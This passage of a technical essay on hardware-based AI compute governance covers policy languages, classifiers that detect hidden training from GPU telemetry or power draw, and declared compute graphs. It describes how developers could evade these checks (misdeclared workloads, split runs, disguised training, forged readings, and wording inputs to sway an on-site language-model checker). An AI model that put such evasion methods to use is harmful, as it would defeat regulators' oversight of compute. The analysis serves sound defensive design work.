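The model is just above the EU's threshold. At 38 percent utilization, the result would be 9.8 × 10²⁴ operations, just below it, so whoever chooses the utilization figure decides whether the rules apply. A regulator could assume 100 percent, which can't understate the number of operations if the other figures are right, but this model would then appear to have used 2.6 × 10²⁵.

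The multiplication is easy to express, even in Cedar if the units are large enough, but trustworthy inputs are harder to get. The chip count and the hours could come from signed device records, but the utilization figure needs performance counters, a scan of the programs the chip runs, or an inference from its power use.

Petrie and Aarne describe two ways to mislead an inspector who relies on declared chips and tasks. A developer could claim that 80 percent of a data centre serves customers and 20 percent trains a model, when all of it is training the model. The declared training compute would then be a fifth of the true amount. Or the developer could present several stages of one training run as unrelated runs, each below the threshold. The distributed log would expose this second method if the stages passed results to one another through monitored channels. To detect the first, an inspector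 would need to know whether a given hour of computation was training, and can't determine that from the number of chips or their speed.

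## Rules about what a workload does

A cap on operations limits how much computation a developer uses, whatever the purpose. Governments may also want rules about the purpose. One example is "inference only", which lets a chip run finished models but not train new ones. In Cedar, this takes one condition:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"run", resource)
when { !context.isTraining };
```

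Another is "no large training run without a safety evaluation":

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"run", resource)
when {
  !context.isTraining ||
  context.total <= 100000 ||
  context.evaluationPassed
};
```

Here `total` is the operations used so far plus those requested, in units of 10²⁰, so the evaluation is required above 10²⁵ operations. An SMT solver could quickly prove that the second policy allows everything the first one does. But the proof treats `isTraining`, like any primitive predicate, as an unknown, so it would hold even if the chip set the field at random.

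The primitive predicates are the hard part. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues suggested that chips could pause training at a compute threshold until the model had gone through an automated capability test. Chips that run finished models could require a signed receipt for the test. Davidad would also require evaluations for some runs that use reinforcement learning or train on biological sequences, and might keep a model's weights encrypted until the model passes.

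Checking the signature on a receipt and comparing its hash with the weights are both routine. But the weights change at every training step, so last week's receipt describes a different model, and the rule has to state how much further training a receipt covers. Trusted code also has to establish that the test ran properly. Petrie and Aarne list this among the more sophisticated checks, along with detecting reinforcement learning, and estimate that exploring such checks would take at least ten person-years. Petrie and colleagues (2025) call their descriptions of these mechanisms rough sketches and are not sure that all the mechanisms are feasible.

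### Rice's theorem and workloads

No guarantee processor can reliably decide in advance whether an arbitrary program will ever train a model, for the same reason that no checker can recognize all firmware that phones home. A workload could run any other program first and perform a training step only if that program stops, so a perfect test would have to determine whether any given program stops, which is impossible. Rice's theorem concerns what a program computes, while training is partly a matter of how it computes, but this argument covers both.

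The problem does not arise if the checker reads the log of a finished run or a workload description that fixes every operation in advance. Petrie and Aarne write that it is "unclear how relevant these limits are" for accelerators. Their caution seems right, because an accelerator mostly performs long sequences of simple operations on large tables of numbers.

A guarantee processor can also refuse to run any program that it cannot check for compliance. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues pointed out that automatic enforcement would otherwise require a regulator to write a system that could analyse any future workload. If developers have to prove compliance instead, they can arrange their workloads to make the proof easy.

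### Recognizing training by its pattern

A pattern classifier infers what a chip is doing from measurements such as its power draw. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already report, sampled once a second. They ran 162 workloads on nine types of GPU and trained a random forest, which combines the answers of 400 decision trees. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, without access to the model or its data. Training has a recognizable pattern partly because it takes about three times as much computation as running a model on the same text.

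The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the samples that were not training. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips that only served customers would have about 3,000 chips wrongly flagged at any time, so a policy that stopped every flagged chip would be unworkable. Because the classifier produces a probability, a policy could set its own threshold, such as `context.trainingPercent < 90`. Approvers would then see the threshold, but retraining the classifier could change what that number means.

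Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier against disguised training over five rounds. New disguises partly succeeded in each round. After retraining, the classifier detected all the disguises it had seen but only 43 to 87 percent of the hardest ones it had not seen. These results assume that the hardware signs the readings, protects them from tampering, and prevents anyone from replacing the classifier.

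Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, object that an operator who controls the software could forge the GPU's readings or replay old ones, so they clamped their own probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and other computation with 97 percent accuracy, on AI models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power draw during the optimizer update, when the chip writes new weights, probably because memory speed limits this step. They tested only one GPU, and an auditor would need physical access to attach the probe.

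A classifier can also check whether a chip's activity matches what the operator declared, much as Dejector accepts only the database queries that an application is supposed to send. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that one H200 drew during permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different. The method caught at least 99.9 percent of the samples of hidden training, although it was built without any examples of training. As a continuous monitor, it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

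Kimpson's method depends on the reference recordings. If they leave out a legitimate kind of work, the monitor raises alarms whenever that work runs, so somebody will notice. But if the operator was secretly training a model during the recording, the monitor can later miss training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors can test the monitor with work they know to be training, but this exposes only some of these failures. Approvers would therefore have to trust the recordings as much as the policy.

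### A language model as the checker

Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model running on site could review usage statistics and logs of the accelerator's programs for disguised violations. Because the model runs locally, developers could check that it sends nothing out. Anyone hiding a violation would also have to worry that a better model might be used to check the old logs a year later. The 2024 report by Petrie and colleagues mentions that the device's general-purpose logic might be a large AI model.

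The policy could then be a single line:

`allow(W) if checker_approves(W)`

An evaluator for this language could be tiny, but the trusted computing base would include a language model's billions of weights, which no approver can read as rules. The party under suspicion would also write some of the model's input, and could word it to influence the decision in ways that wouldn't work on a counter. If rival blocs used different models, their guarantee processors would sometimes return different decisions and lock the device. A language model therefore seems better suited to choosing cases for human inspectors than to making the final decision.

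### Declaring the computation

A guarantee processor could require a workload description and check it, instead of guessing from patterns. Petrie and Aarne call this description a compute graph declaration because it shows how the chips calculate each block of data from earlier blocks. The description could use a fairly short list of operations, since accelerators mainly do arithmetic on large tables.

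In a static declaration, the developer describes the whole computation before it starts. The guarantee processor can check the declaration against every rule, then confirm that the accelerator follows it. This suits a model that performs the same operations whatever its input.

Many current models don't work that way. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses which of them will process each token, a word or part of a word. Suppose the model has 60 layers with eight experts each, and the router picks two experts per layer. There are 28 possible pairs in each layer, so a single token could take any of

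28⁶⁰ ≈ 10⁸⁷

routes. The route depends on numbers that the model has not yet calculated, so the developer can't declare it in advance. Nothing here is undecidable. The developer could declare a plan that runs all eight experts for every token and discards six of the results, but that would take four times as much expert computation. Similarly, a chatbot's reply has no fixed length, though a plan could set a maximum.

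In a dynamic declaration, the developer declares each operation as the accelerator performs it. The log then contains only the route the token took, and the checker can ignore other routes. Petrie and Aarne recommend this approach for ambitious research, because it would be more reliable than pattern classifiers and less restrictive than a fixed framework. However, the checker might find a violation only after it has begun. The delay would matter less if the guarantee processor refused to release a model's weights until the check was complete.

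The logs would also be large. Petrie and Aarne estimate 10 kilobytes of logs a second for each accelerator, so a cluster of 100,000 would produce a gigabyte a second, or about 2.6 petabytes in a 30-day run. With a million accelerators, the rate would be 10 gigabytes a second, faster than a solid-state drive can write. A single guarantee processor couldn't keep a copy of the whole log, so the processors would have to split the analysis, perhaps each time the developer saved a copy of the weights.

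Some rules need only a short summary of the log, as operation counting does. For a ban on training with biological sequences, the processor could keep one bit for each block of data and set it if any of the block's inputs has its bit set. Combining bits with "or" gives the same result in any order and with repeats, like taking the maximum in the operation log. Trusted code would still have to recognize biological sequences when they entered the cluster.

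The guarantee processor also has to check that the declarations are true. Suppose it can recompute one in every 192 numbers in each result. If 1,000 numbers differ from what the declared operation would produce, the chance of missing them all is

(191/192)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5%

If 100 numbers differ, the chance rises to 59 percent. Substituting a different operation would usually change millions of numbers, so random checks should expose it. The test must tolerate small rounding differences between chips that perform the same operation correctly. It also assumes that the processor reads the accelerator's memory correctly, and Petrie and Aarne leave open how hard it would be to falsify those reads.

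### A definition of training

With an accurate log, a policy could define training instead of relying on a primitive predicate. Suppose `made_from(Y, X)` records that the chip calculated block Y directly from block X, `replaces(V, W)` that V took the place of W for later use, and `outside(D)` that D came from outside the cluster. A first attempt in Datalog needs three rules:

```
depends(Y, X) if made_from(Y, X)
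depends(Z, X) if depends(Y, X) and made_from(Z, Y)
is_training if replaces(V, W) and depends(V, W) and depends(V, D) and outside(D)
```

The last rule applies when a new version of a block depends on both the old version and outside data. In a training step, the chip uses the old weights and a batch of text to calculate how the weights should change, then replaces the old weights, so the rule correctly identifies the step as training. The rule doesn't apply when a model answers a question without replacing anything.

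But most chatbots keep a cache of intermediate results so they don't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new word. The chip calculates each version of the cache from the previous one and the user's latest message, so the rule counts an ordinary conversation as training.

The author could exempt any block that the device erases when the conversation ends. Keeping notes on an assistant's users between conversations would then count as training, and approvers might disagree about whether it should. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules. Developers can now make a model more capable by using more computation for each answer, which a rule that permits only inference would allow.

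Putting a definition in the policy at least lets approvers see and debate such choices. Applying the definition directly would take a lot of computation, because a log with a million blocks could produce up to a trillion `depends` facts. A device would probably need to summarize the log first, and the summarizing code would become part of the trusted computing base.

### Frameworks that leave operations out

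Developers could also be limited to running what a trusted programming framework offers. Petrie and Aarne explain that such a framework could omit the operations that a rule forbids, or require developers to enter details such as the model's size, so that those details are easy to check. It could also rule out loops that depend on the data by requiring static declarations.

To enforce an inference-only rule, the framework would have to control where results can go, for example by loading weights from a signed file into memory that no program can overwrite. Omitting a command called "train" would not be enough, because training consists largely of matrix multiplications, which inference needs too. In a similar idea from the 2024 report by Petrie and colleagues, a regulator signs trusted workloads, such as inference with a model it knows to be safe. The predicate then only has to verify a signature,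 and people do the hard work of judging the program before they sign it.

This applies the LangSec remedy to workloads. Unlike a restricted policy language, it also constrains developers, who would have to wait for an update before using a new kind of operation. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting an existing tool such as PyTorch, a popular library for building AI models, but warn that its code may contain vulnerabilities because security was not an original design goal.

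### Where the complexity goes

With any of these methods, the policy can stay short while the code beneath it grows.

| Method | What approvers have to trust | What a new kind of rule may need |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern classifier | The sensors, the example workloads and the classifier | New examples, and sometimes new measurements |
| Language model | The model and the logs it reads | New instructions or a new model |
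| Static declaration | The code that checks the plan and compares it with the execution | A new test for plans |
| Dynamic declaration | The code that records operations and recomputes samples | A new test for logs |
| Restricted framework | Every operation in the framework | New operations, or limits on old ones |

If a new test is a primitive predicate, it normally arrives as firmware, and the limits of the policy language don't apply to it. A policy written in a language without loops can call a predicate that loops forever. As with operation counting, comparing two policies would not reveal a change in the code behind `isTraining`, such as one that makes it return "true" for all of one company's workloads.

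Designers can limit some of the damage from a faulty predicate by running each predicate in an isolated part of the guarantee processor, giving it only the facts it needs, capping its running time and accepting only a yes or no in return. The faulty predicate could still give wrong answers, but it could not send data or alter the signature check.

They could also load some predicates as data. Each tree in Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is a series of checks, such as whether average power exceeds a certain value. A fixed evaluator could read the trees from a table, so retraining would not require new firmware. Evaluation would always finish within a known number of steps and have no side effects. But approvers who read all 400 trees would still not know whether the classifier recognized training. In two of the five rounds of disguises, Rahman and Tajdari also added new measurements, and calculating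 those would still require new firmware.

Moving complexity into predicates can still be worthwhile if many policies share the predicates and they rarely change. Linux made a similar trade when it moved long loops into a helper function. If approvers pass 20 policies a year but the predicates change only twice, they review two pieces of general-purpose code instead of 20. This works well for signature checks and operation counts, whose definitions are stable, but less well for a classifier that needs an update whenever developers find a new way to disguise a workload.

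### Proving expressive code correct

If Davidad is right about software security, rules may not need to be written in a small language. He cites the HACMS project and argues that defenders who do everything possible will always win in software, and he expects AI to make the necessary proofs much easier to produce. He thinks the remaining work is development rather than new mathematics. One example is adding Nvidia's drivers to seL4, an operating system kernel with a formal proof of correctness, and verifying them. He is less certain that engineers can protect the hardware from physical and electromagnetic attacks.

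If he is right, approvers could require every firmware update to come with a proof that it has no memory errors and never sends data to an outside authority. A small, fixed program could check the proof. Rice's theorem would not prevent this, because the update's author would find the proof and the device would only verify it. The risk of exploitable bugs would then be a much weaker reason to restrict the language.

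A proof still needs an exact statement of what the code should do. For operation counting, engineers could prove that the total never falls below the number of operations that contributed to a model. For a pattern classifier, they could prove that the code evaluates all 400 trees correctly, but not that the trees recognize training. That proof would need a mathematical definition of training. The Datalog rules provide such a definition, so engineers could prove that faster code gives the same answers as the rules. People would still have to decide whether a chatbot's cache should count.

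Approvers may also have little time for review, because Davidad wants policies to be updatable about every ten minutes so that governments can respond to an AI catastrophe. In that time, approvers could lower a limit or combine existing predicates in a new rule, and an SMT solver could compare the result with the old rule. They could perhaps also check a proof about new code, but they could hardly decide what a new predicate should recognize. If no existing predicate could detect the danger, they would probably have to use a cruder rule, such as one that stops every large cluster.
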